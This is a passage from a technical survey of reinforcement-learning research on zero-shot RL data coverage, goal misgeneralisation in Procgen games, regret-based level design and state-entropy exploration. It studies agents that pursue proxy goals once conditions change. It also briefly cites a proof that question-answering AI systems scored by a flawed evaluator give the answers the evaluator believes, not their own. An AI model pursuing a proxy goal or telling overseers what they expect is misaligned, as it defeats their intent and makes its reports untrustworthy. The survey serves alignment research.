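| APS (skills and entropy) | 600 | 583 | 690 | 410 |
| Proto-RL (entropy) | 666 | 504 | 222 | 326 |

The choice of data hardly mattered for Walker, but it made a threefold difference for Quadruped. Offline TD3, which trained on each task's reward, also did badly with the Proto-RL data for Quadruped, so the data were probably the problem. However, Proto-RL had scored higher than APS on Quadruped after fine-tuning on URLB, so a method can score well after fine-tuning even if the data it collects are poor.

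In the paper's headline result, FB reached 81% of offline TD3's performance on average, and 85% with RND data. These percentages compare two learners given the same data, so if the data lack something a task requires, both fail and the percentage can still be high. Touati and colleagues note that one method's average looked artificially good because TD3 scored so low with the Proto-RL data for Quadruped.

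### When the data are few or narrow

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, compared FB on data from RND, DIAYN and random actions. They also developed a conservative version, VC-FB, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data for all rewards at once, much as CQL does for one. Scores cover 17 tasks:

| Data | FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|
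| RND, full | 389 | 390 |
| DIAYN, full | 269 | 280 |
| Random, full | 111 | 131 |
| All three, full | 256 | 267 |
| All three, cut to 100,000 transitions each | 99 | 148 |

When the data was smaller or less varied, FB predicted higher values but its policies got less reward. In one experiment, the researchers removed every action that pushed left from RND's maze data. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. VC-FB reached both, but FB reached neither because it overestimated the value of the missing actions. A conservative learner can make up for some gaps in the data, but it gained little from small random data sets, which probably contained too little information.

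Results were even worse on narrow data, which came from agents that had practised a single task. FB scored 10% as high as CQL, which trained on that task's reward. VC-FB scored almost seven times as high as FB but still lower than CQL.

None of the three collection methods in this comparison maximises state entropy. The researchers ranked the data by how well offline TD3 learned the maze from them, which does not directly measure coverage. The results show how much the data matter, but not whether more state entropy would have helped.

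Errors can occur even when exploration is wide, so some failures that look like poor exploration may come from the learner. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) examined FB's estimates of future visits after training on RND data for Walker. Many were negative, which is impossible for a number of visits, and others were enormous. The paper's method, BREEZE, learns values only from actions in the data and uses more expressive networks. It matched or came close to the best earlier results on ExORL.

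### Letting the agent choose its own data

Since 2025, several groups have used the zero-shot agent itself to decide where to explore. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of F on the same data. Every 100 steps, the agent looks for the z whose policy value the copies disagree on most, and follows that policy. On 15 tasks in five environments, it needed fewer steps than an FB agent that picked z at random, though the difference was small for Cheetah. Random actions did much worse than either. The comparison did not include an entropy method.

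Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, do maximise entropy. They found that, on a simulated four-legged robot, an FB agent that picks z at random soon stops finding new behaviour. Their agent, FB-MEBE, estimates the density q of the states in its buffer and usually picks one of those states as a goal, weighting each by 1/q². If nine tenths of the stored states lie in one region and a tenth in another of equal size, nine in ten of these goals come from the region with fewer states.

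FB-MEBE had the highest entropy of the methods tested and the highest average score on 17 tasks that required moving at a given velocity, mainly because it did better at high speeds. On tasks that required tilting the body, it was better at large angles but worse at small ones, and its average score only matched that of the best alternative. Hu and colleagues suggest that it spent too much of its training on extreme poses. The trained agent also worked on a real robot without further training.

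However, the robot did not explore all its states evenly. The researchers measured density only in the two horizontal velocities for the velocity tasks, and in three numbers describing the body's tilt for the other tasks. The rewards depended on much the same quantities. The result supports entropy maximisation when the designer knows roughly what later rewards will depend on, but it provides little evidence about other rewards.

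Another approach is to use recordings of human movement instead of requiring a data set with full coverage. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a humanoid robot with FB in a simulator and uses such recordings to keep its behaviour natural. This makes training practical for a complex body, but the recordings then influence which behaviour the agent learns.

The agent also needs to find out what the new reward is. Most of these tests supply labelled data, but a robot in a new task may have to discover the reward by trial and error. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the trained model to generate policies for this search, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

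### A dozen rewards against every reward

The theoretical guarantee holds even for a reward that an adversary has chosen after seeing the data. If π_r is the policy computed for reward r, J its expected total reward and J* the best any policy can achieve, the quantity to keep small is

max over r of [J*(r) − J(π_r, r)].

Most experiments measure something closer to the average of J(π_r, r) over a short list of rewards. Zero-shot methods also train for an average. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) analyses them as maximising the expected return under a prior distribution over rewards. If the data miss one room out of 50 and each reward is for reaching one room, the average score can still be 98% of the best possible. The worst-case score would be zero, because the reward could be in the missing room.

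The rewards in these tests are also easy to anticipate, because people designed them to make a robot do something recognisable, such as stand, run or reach a target. Even if Touati's 13 tasks had been a random sample of all rewards and the agent had succeeded on every one, this would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 21%, and an adversary needs only one reward on which the agent fails.

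Scoring methods can hide failures too. Jeen and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the lowest quarter of the scores. This makes comparisons less sensitive to a few unusual runs, but a gap in coverage would show up in those low scores.

An agent can miss or misestimate the reward at a rare state even if the data include that state. Suppose the state makes up one in 100,000 stored states and is the only one with a reward. A random sample of 10,000 labelled states contains it less than 10% of the time, and otherwise the agent sees no reward. With successor features, the agent fits the reward by least squares, which minimises the average squared error over the data. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this can leave large errors at the states with the highest rewards, so the chosen policy may not be the best one the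 agent has learned.

A stricter benchmark could reward each state on a long list in turn and compare the policy learned from the data with one trained online to reach the same state. The main result would be the lowest ratio between the two policies' scores. The benchmark's designers would have to train a policy online for every state on the list, but only once. Zhang's table of lowest scores is the closest existing example.

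Even a perfect result would apply only to the environment the agent explored. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports that behavioural foundation models adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail when the environment changes.

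## Can exploration reach the states where a goal and its proxy differ?

An agent that has learned a proxy goal usually shows it only after its environment changes. More exploration before the change can help only if the training levels contain reachable states where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. In the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, the training levels contain almost no such states.

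### Four games and what their levels allow

Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They generally trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then changed one thing about the levels.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin anywhere within reach | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
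| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | One yellow line, in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward only for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, a wall stops the agent from getting past the coin, so moving right is never a mistake. In Maze I, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, whichever square the mouse is on.

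In Maze II, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to it. It had apparently learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. The two goals differ only in a level with a red line or some other yellow object, and no training level has either. In these three games, no policy can reach a state during training where the goal and its proxy differ, however well it explores.

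Keys and Chests is less clear-cut. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key, so the difference between the number of chests and the number of keys never changes within a level. A level that starts with three keys and six chests will always have three more chests than keys, counting the keys the agent carries. No policy can produce the surplus of keys that exposed the proxy goal in the test.

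The two goals conflict slightly in training. An agent that has a key and is standing in front of a chest can open the chest at once or fetch another key first. But the discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduced the value of the chest by only 2%.

Langosco's group also trained agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of CoinRun levels, and these agents missed it far less often. In Maze I, the group trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

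### When does a level distinguish two goals?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return more than C below the best possible return. Return here means the expected discounted reward under the intended goal.

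Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is 10 steps away, and the corner lies in another direction. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999⁹, or 0.991. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets a return of 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.991.

The word "some" matters if a wall cuts off the corner. Every policy is then equally good for the proxy goal, including one that ignores the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeking mouse might eat the cheese.

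A proxy-distinguishing shift is a change in how often distinguishing levels occur. In training, a share α of levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In Langosco's main experiments, α is zero, or close to zero in Keys and Chests.

Under these definitions, whether a level is distinguishing depends on where the agent starts. We can apply them to a single state by asking whether a level that started there would be distinguishing. A non-distinguishing level may then contain distinguishing states away from the usual route. For example, a maze might have cheese in the corner and a trapdoor to a second maze, where the cheese is not in the corner. A mouse that is good at reaching either the cheese or the corner goes straight to the first corner and never sees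 the second maze, but a mouse that explores would see it.

### Good on average, or good in the worst level

Ordinary training tries to maximize average return over the training levels, and in practice finds a policy within some ε of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek's group prove that when α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best average in training but optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its return is more than βC below the best possible.

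The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that is bad for the intended goal. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.9, a mouse can score within 0.01 of the best average in training and then lose more than 0.9 in every deployment level. The theorem shows that this policy would look successful in training, but it does not show that training will produce it.

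Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent tries to minimize that regret. A policy within ε of the optimum by this measure is within ε of the best possible return under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the designer does not need to know what it is. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return under every distribution over levels must meet the regret criterion.

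The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything that determines the right action. Suppose two levels look the same but require different actions, so no policy can get its regret below 0.5 in the worst mixture of the two. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level.

It also matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the agent's return, because an adversary that looks for low returns can choose levels where no agent can succeed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner-cheese levels. The agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels.

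### Random levels against chosen levels

The researchers tested the theory in three 13 × 13 grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third, a version of Keys and Chests, has 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

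They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomisation draws every batch of levels at random from the training mix.
- PLR⊥ (robust prioritised level replay) also draws levels at random, but it stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those.
- ACCEL does the same and adds edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not the cheese, so they could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

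With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and less than about 1% in the dish game. A run in the corner game draws about 1.56 million levels, so at a 1% share the mouse saw roughly 15,600 levels with randomly placed cheese and still tended to go to the corner.

All the regret-based methods handled a 1% share of distinguishing levels in the corner game. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact regret, worked well in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, a run of 200 million steps generates only about 16 distinguishing levels, but ACCEL can keep copying and editing the ones it finds.

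Longer training with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

Standard regret-based methods failed when the training mix contained no levels that distinguished the goal from its proxy, because they had none to store or copy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere succeeded even then by creating those levels itself.

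The other main failure came from estimating regret. Outside experiments like these, nobody knows the best possible return in a level, so the practical methods use the highest return the agent has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by chance. Suppose it could open all three but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary discards the level. Wider exploration within the level might help, since one run that opened all three chests would correct the estimate.

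The researchers tested a policy from each configuration on 122 cheese positions in the same maze. Even where training mostly succeeded, some policies failed at isolated positions.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) cites the result that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the level designer reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. This guarantee does not apply if the designer misjudges regret.

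### When the level fixes the difference

An agent that maximises state entropy controls where it goes but not which level it gets. Let ℓ be the layout, including the position of the cheese, and x the position of the mouse. The chain rule for entropy gives

H(ℓ, x) = H(ℓ) + H(x | ℓ).

The first term is the entropy of the layout, which the designer sets. The mouse can raise only the second term, the entropy of its position given the layout. With 1,000 equally likely mazes of 100 reachable squares each, the maximum total is ln 1,000 + ln 100 = 11.51 nats. A mouse can reach this maximum without ever seeing cheese outside the corner.

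No exploration objective, including the cross-entropy objective and L1-Coverage, can make an agent visit a state that no policy can reach. The theory of reward-free exploration treats such states as irrelevant.

The designer, by contrast, could easily supply the missing entropy. Placing the cheese evenly over 122 squares instead of always in the corner would add ln 122 = 4.80 nats to H(ℓ). But entropy is a poor guide for the designer as well, because the useful levels are those in which pursuing the proxy goal greatly reduces the agent's reward. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failures, yet it would add only about 0.19 nats if there were 100 possible positions. Spreading the cheese over the nine squares nearest the corner would add 2.20 nats, but a mouse that ran to the corner would still end up close to the cheese.

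The chain-rule argument needs qualifying if episodes vary in length, because the agent can then partly control the share of time it spends in each layout. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing, and the agent stays in these for 128 steps but finishes all others in 10. It then spends about 11% of its time in distinguishing levels, but it still cannot reach a layout that never occurs.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge substantially elsewhere, a training method that could return any agent optimal on those distributions may return one that pursues the wrong goal outside training, even if every training reward was correct.

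Which goal the agent learns in an ambiguous environment depends on the learner's tendencies. In the dish game, for example, Abdel Sadek's group normally showed the agent the position of the dish in six separate input channels and that of the cheese in one. When they reduced the dish to one channel, even domain randomisation became fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. The designer can try to influence these tendencies, but a better exploration policy does not change them if every state it reaches fits both goals.

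### When the state is too rare to count

Some states where the goal and its proxy differ can be reached, but so rarely that even a provably good exploration method may ignore them. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of ε/(2SL²) under the best policy for reaching the state. With S = 1,000 states, episodes of L = 100 steps and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁹, or one episode in 200 million.

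Suppose a room opens only if 28 coin flips outside the agent's control all come up heads. The probability is 2⁻²⁸, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is just below the threshold. A planner may have no information about this room and choose terrible actions there. Since rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the agent can lose at most 100 per episode, so its average loss from this room is less than 4 × 10⁻⁷.

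That average is over the starting states used in training, but in deployment the agent may start in the room. If it does so in 1% of episodes, its average loss can be as high as 1, ten times the intended accuracy. If it always starts there, it can lose all 100. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the change of starting state makes an insignificant state significant.

In practice, agents miss states that are much easier to reach. A run of 200 million steps contains 2 million episodes of 100 steps. Even if the agent spent the whole run trying to reach a state at the threshold, it would have only a 1% chance of reaching it. A maximum-entropy policy can also neglect a state that another policy reaches in one episode in ten, as in the two-step example.

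Training on average return has the same weakness. Under Abdel Sadek's negative result, an agent can fail in the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy if their share is at most ε. Under Jin's guarantee, it can fail in states that contribute almost nothing to the average. Better exploration cannot raise the probability of 28 heads, but a designer with a simulator can start some training episodes in the room. This makes the room more common in training, as regret-based methods do with distinguishing levels.

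### When the agent can get there

Coverage can help when a state where the goal and its proxy differ is both reachable and significant, like the second maze below the trapdoor. A mouse trained only on reward soon stops stepping on the trapdoor because the cheese in the first corner is closer. A mouse that maximises state entropy has a reason to go down, since visiting a second maze of equal size could increase that entropy by up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

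*Bad Habits* (2023) calls the underlying problem policy confounding. An agent that keeps following the same paths can learn correlations that hold only on those paths, and it then behaves badly if something pushes it off them. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes coping with other paths through the same environment from coping with a changed environment. Exploring within a level directly gives the agent experience only of other paths.

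In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the goal and its proxy differed in states without monsters, which agents saw regularly only if their training episodes were longer than 25 steps. The paper does not report how often the best policy could have cleared the grid within 25 steps, so it is unclear whether better exploration alone would have been enough to reach those states regularly.

In another of their examples, the agent's own improvement leads it to a state where the goal and its proxy differ. The agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The intended goal is to chop sustainably, and the proxy is to chop as fast as possible. While the agent was unskilled, there were usually about ten trees, and chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment and received almost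 no reward for a long time. It then learned to leave trees alone when few were standing, and the forest recovered to between six and nine trees.

An agent that maximised state entropy would have a reason to visit states with few trees early on, before it had learned a habit of chopping fast. But this kind of exploration can do permanent damage. When Shah's group set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and none grew back.

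### A correct reward, and a learner that uses it

An agent that visits a state where the goal and its proxy differ, but receives no reward there, does not learn which goal is intended. URLB empties the replay buffer before fine-tuning, so the agent learns the value of such a state only if it visits the state again. ExORL avoids this by computing a reward for every stored transition.

The reward must also be correct in the unusual states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, but they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these levels. Suppose the reward comes from a pressure plate in the corner of each maze instead of from the cheese. The plate gives correct rewards in the first maze, but in the second it rewards the mouse for ignoring the cheese. Exploring the second maze would then teach the mouse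 the wrong goal, whereas the first maze alone leaves the goal ambiguous.

Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for AI systems that answer questions and receive scores from an evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator believes, not the ones the agent believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, this outcome is possible but not certain.

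Correct rewards help only if the learner changes its behaviour in response to them. If it stores a separate value for every state in a table, enough data from the second maze will lead it to the right actions there. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so what it learns in common states also affects its behaviour in rare ones. The mouse had correct rewards throughout and met some 15,600 randomly placed cheeses, but it still tended to go to the corner. The rewards were also correct in the monster game, where the agent trained on short episodes received them for apples and never for shields.

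An agent's policy and critic can also learn different proxy goals. In Langosco's CoinRun agents, the critic predicted much higher future reward near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible, across 950 images. When the researchers let the agent pass through the final wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. Training in states where the goal and its proxies differ would have to correct both networks.

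Exploration therefore helps to the extent that it raises the share of states where the goal and its proxy differ in the data the learner trains on with a reward. If a mouse goes through the trapdoor once in 10,000 episodes, a policy that ignores the second maze loses at most 0.0001 on average. If exploration raises this to half of all episodes, and the learner trains on that data with correct rewards, the same policy can lose up to 0.5, so training is much more likely to correct it.

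## Does wider exploration in training lead agents to the intended goal?

In several experiments, agents that explored more widely earned more reward when conditions changed. But none of them counted how often the agent pursued a proxy goal. An agent can earn little reward either because it competently pursues the wrong goal or because it gets lost, so higher reward after wider exploration may only show that the agent has become more capable.

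### How a good policy creates a misleading clue

An agent's own habits can make an irrelevant feature predict the reward, a problem called policy confounding. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek illustrate it with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It then moves right and chooses between a green goal at the top and a purple goal at the bottom. The reward is 1 for the goal that matches the signal and −1 for the other, minus 0.1 for every step.

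Once the agent has learned the task, it takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its position then shows which signal it saw, so its network can forget the signal without losing any reward. The rule "on the upper path, go to the green goal" works only because the agent's policy takes the upper path after a green signal.

Wider exploration weakens the link between the agent's position and the signal. Suppose random moves put the agent on the path that doesn't match the signal in a share q of training episodes. An agent that relies on its position then gets −1 instead of 1 in those episodes, so its average reward falls by 2q. The loss is 0 when q is 0, 0.02 when q is 1%, and 0.4 when q is 20%. At q = 50%, position carries no information about the signal.

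Suau's group trained agents in the ordinary maze and tested them with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. With PPO, a standard method that learns only from the current policy's data, the return in the icy maze first rose and then fell as the agent settled on particular paths. DQN, which learns action values from a replay buffer, kept performing optimally on ice when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but got worse when it held only the last 10,000. Continuing to choose a random action 10% of the time prevented this decline even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented its decline.

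In another of their environments, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. Random actions were not enough there, probably because random steps rarely take an agent all the way to the door without the key.

The curves show average return over 10 runs, which cannot distinguish pursuit of a proxy goal from incompetence. Going straight to the wrong goal lowers an agent's return by 2, and so does wandering for 20 extra steps before finding the right one. A separate analysis of the PPO networks gives stronger evidence of a learned habit, since it showed that they did not use information they needed.

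The learning rule also matters. Many policy-gradient methods update the policy using an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value the network assigns to the situation. *Breaking Habits* shows that this shrinks the updates for whatever the agent does most often. Suppose the network uses only the agent's position, and in 99% of the data from near the door, the agent has the key and moves right. The advantage for that common case is only 1% of the difference in value between it and the alternatives, while the advantage for a case that makes up 1% of the data is 99% of the difference.

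In three small environments, agents trained with advantages coped when they left their usual paths, while agents trained with plain action values did not. However, PPO agents still formed habits in the earlier experiments, although PPO normally uses advantages too. Batch size and advantage scaling also affected what the agents learned. No weighting can help with a rare case that never appears in the data.

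### Learning from more starting points

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tested two ways of exploring a five-by-five grid. In training, both agents always started in the same corner, four moves from the goal. In the test, they started in a different corner, eight moves away. One agent explored by occasionally choosing a random action, and the other added a bonus (known as UCB) to the value of actions it had rarely tried.

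Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. After 1,000 episodes, the agent with the bonus also reliably took the best route from the new corner, while the agent without it did much worse and its results varied widely over 100 runs. These agents stored a separate value for every square and action, and the goal never moved. The failures therefore occurred because the agent had learned too little about unfamiliar squares, not because it carried over a proxy goal from familiar ones.

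Jiang's group explain the result with a known bound on how many steps an agent needs to learn accurate values everywhere. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of visits to the least-visited state-action pair. This is a reason to cover all state-action pairs, but not necessarily to maximize state entropy, since a maximum-entropy policy can leave a reachable state almost unvisited.

The group developed EDE for games with image input. EDE trains several predictors of future reward and favours actions for which their predictions differ. Its parallel workers explore to different degrees. On Procgen, its median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of the same type. In the survival game Crafter, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same learner with its usual exploration.

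EDE rewards uncertainty rather than visiting states evenly, so this is only indirect evidence about state entropy. Crafter also generates a new level for every episode in both training and testing, so scores there partly reflect faster learning. On Procgen, making the workers explore to different degrees helped less than the uncertainty bonus, and combining the two worked best, so the improvement did not come from more varied data alone.

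*Explore-Go* (2024) points out that the agent could have reached the new corner in Jiang's grid during training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of exploration helping in a harder case, where no policy could have reached the new situations during training. An agent starts at one end of a cross and has to move to the centre. There are four training versions, each with a different starting end and background colour.

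An agent that always takes the best action sees only four combinations of colour and starting end, so it can choose the correct move from the colour alone. If it also visits the other ends in each version, it sees all 16 combinations. Each colour then occurs with all four correct actions, so colour no longer predicts which one to take. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training versions but failed when the background was a new colour, white. An agent trained from more starting points handled the white background.

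Exploration during training can therefore help an agent in a level it never trained on, but only if moving around can break the misleading correlation between the proxy and the intended goal. If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, the mouse cannot break that correlation wherever it goes.

Weltevrede's method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps. The agent then learns the task from wherever it ended up, without training on the exploratory steps. The researchers trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room grid and tested them on 200 others, with new combinations of doorways and goal position. For the same total number of steps, Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO. It also helped in a first-person labyrinth where the agent had to find a green vest.

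More exploration was not always better. One DQN agent had parallel workers that explored to different degrees throughout training, as in EDE. It tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than the Explore-Go agent but did worse on new layouts. Increasing the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN agent from 0.01 to 0.5 gave a similar result. In both cases the agent's value estimates were less accurate than Explore-Go's.

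Weltevrede and colleagues explain that the estimated value of an exploratory step depends on the reward expected afterwards. If the agent then takes another exploratory action, it does not learn what reward its normal policy would have collected. Explore-Go avoids this by following the normal policy from the point where exploration ends. The group acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this effect. The experiments also measure only task performance, so they cannot show whether an agent that fails in a new layout is lost or heading for a familiar goal position.

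### ExpGen: exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman and colleagues first observed that exploring transfers to new levels more easily than earning reward does. They trained a policy to maximise state entropy on 200 Procgen levels, using the distance between shrunken images as the reward. In new mazes, this policy's exploration score was 1.7% lower than in training, while the gap for a policy trained on the task's reward was 38.8%. The gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% in the game Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. These percentages refer to different rewards, so they do not show that the exploring policy would do well at the task.

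The ExpGen method combines a maximum-entropy policy with ten policies trained on the task's reward. In a new level, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten policies agree on it. Otherwise, it follows the maximum-entropy policy for a small random number of steps, in the hope of reaching a place where enough of the ten agree again.

The table gives average scores on new levels for some of the 16 games. LEEP is an earlier ensemble method that acts more randomly when its policies disagree. IDAAC is designed to make the policy ignore irrelevant differences between levels.

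| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 |

ExpGen did best in Maze, Heist and Jumper, where the agent has to find its way through new layouts. Combining it with IDAAC raised the scores to 18.5 in BigFish and 23.6 in Plunder.

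These gains come from exploring during the test. The ten policies learn the task in the ordinary way, so ExpGen does not show what happens when a reward-seeking agent explores more in training. Another experiment came closer to testing this by training a single policy on a weighted sum of the task's reward and the exploration reward. The best version, which put 10% of the weight on exploration, did better than PPO in Maze but worse than ExpGen.

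Procgen scores are also weak evidence about proxy goals. The tests used ordinary CoinRun levels, where an agent that just runs right scores as well as one that seeks the coin. Disagreement between the policies might not reveal a proxy goal either. If all ten policies had trained with the cheese in the corner, they would probably agree on going to the corner, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

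### Spreading visits in the hardest environments

An agent that maximises average entropy over several environments can do well in the common ones and badly in a rare, difficult one. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021) therefore maximise the average entropy of only the lowest-entropy fraction α of runs in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*. Suppose eight runs in an easy environment have an entropy of 3 nats each, and two runs in a hard one have 1 nat each. A new policy lowers the entropy of each easy run to 2.8 nats and raises that of each hard run to 1.5. The overall average falls from 2.6 to 2.54, but the average of the lowest 20% rises from 1 to 1.5, so the new policy scores higher when α = 0.2.

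αMEPOL collects a batch of runs, estimates the entropy of each from nearest-neighbour distances, and updates the policy using only those with the lowest entropy. The main test used a four-room grid on a slope, which helped the agent reach the far rooms in 80% of runs and worked against it in the other 20%. The baseline, MEPOL, uses all the runs. The two methods had about the same average entropy, but MEPOL did poorly on the adverse slope, whereas αMEPOL did about equally well on both slopes.

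The researchers then fine-tuned the policies to reach 50 randomly chosen goals. On the adverse slope, starting from MEPOL's policy was not significantly better than starting from a random policy, while αMEPOL's policy learned well. αMEPOL also had an advantage in the hardest environment with ten grids, with an Ant robot climbing stairs, and with image inputs. With images, it did slightly worse than MEPOL in the easier environment.

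Fine-tuning used the same set of environments as pretraining, with a reward for the new goal. The experiments therefore show that the agent learned faster, but not that it would pursue the intended goal in a new environment. Low entropy is also a poor way to identify the levels that matter for proxy goals. Moving the cheese out of the corner hardly changes how evenly a mouse can cover a maze, so αMEPOL is unlikely to prioritise such a maze, whereas regret-based level selection would.

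### What state entropy protects against

An agent can also pursue the task and state entropy together, by maximising its expected reward plus α times H(d), where α is now a weight. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this protects the agent against certain changes in the reward. For any policy, the lowest expected reward over a set of altered rewards is

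E[r] + α(H(d) − ln S) − ε,

where S is the number of states and E[r] is the expected original reward. If r(s) is the policy's average reward in state s and r̃(s) the altered one, the set contains all rewards with

α ln[(1/S) Σ exp((r(s) − r̃(s))/α)] ≤ ε.

The budget ε limits how much damage the change in reward can do. The worst change lowers the reward in state s by ε + α ln(S d(s)), where S is the number of states and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s. The reward falls most in the states where the agent spends the most time, so spreading visits reduces the damage. With 100 states, a state that takes up half the agent's time loses ε + 3.9α, while a state with an equal share of 1% loses ε.

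The weight α determines which reward changes state entropy protects against. When α is close to zero, the reward in any state can fall by at most ε. When α is very large, only the average fall across all states is limited to ε, so with 100 states the reward in a single state can fall by 100ε. Action entropy instead protects against changes to the rewards of particular actions within a state.

Protection against changes in the transitions is weaker. Ashlag and colleagues prove a minimum return if the change does not shift the agent's visits too far, but they do not claim that the bound is tight. They also prove that no entropy term can capture the worst case exactly. If every state has the same reward, changing the transitions cannot affect the return, so the correct penalty is zero. An entropy term does not depend on the reward, so it cannot give the correct penalty both in this case and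 in environments where the change affects the return.

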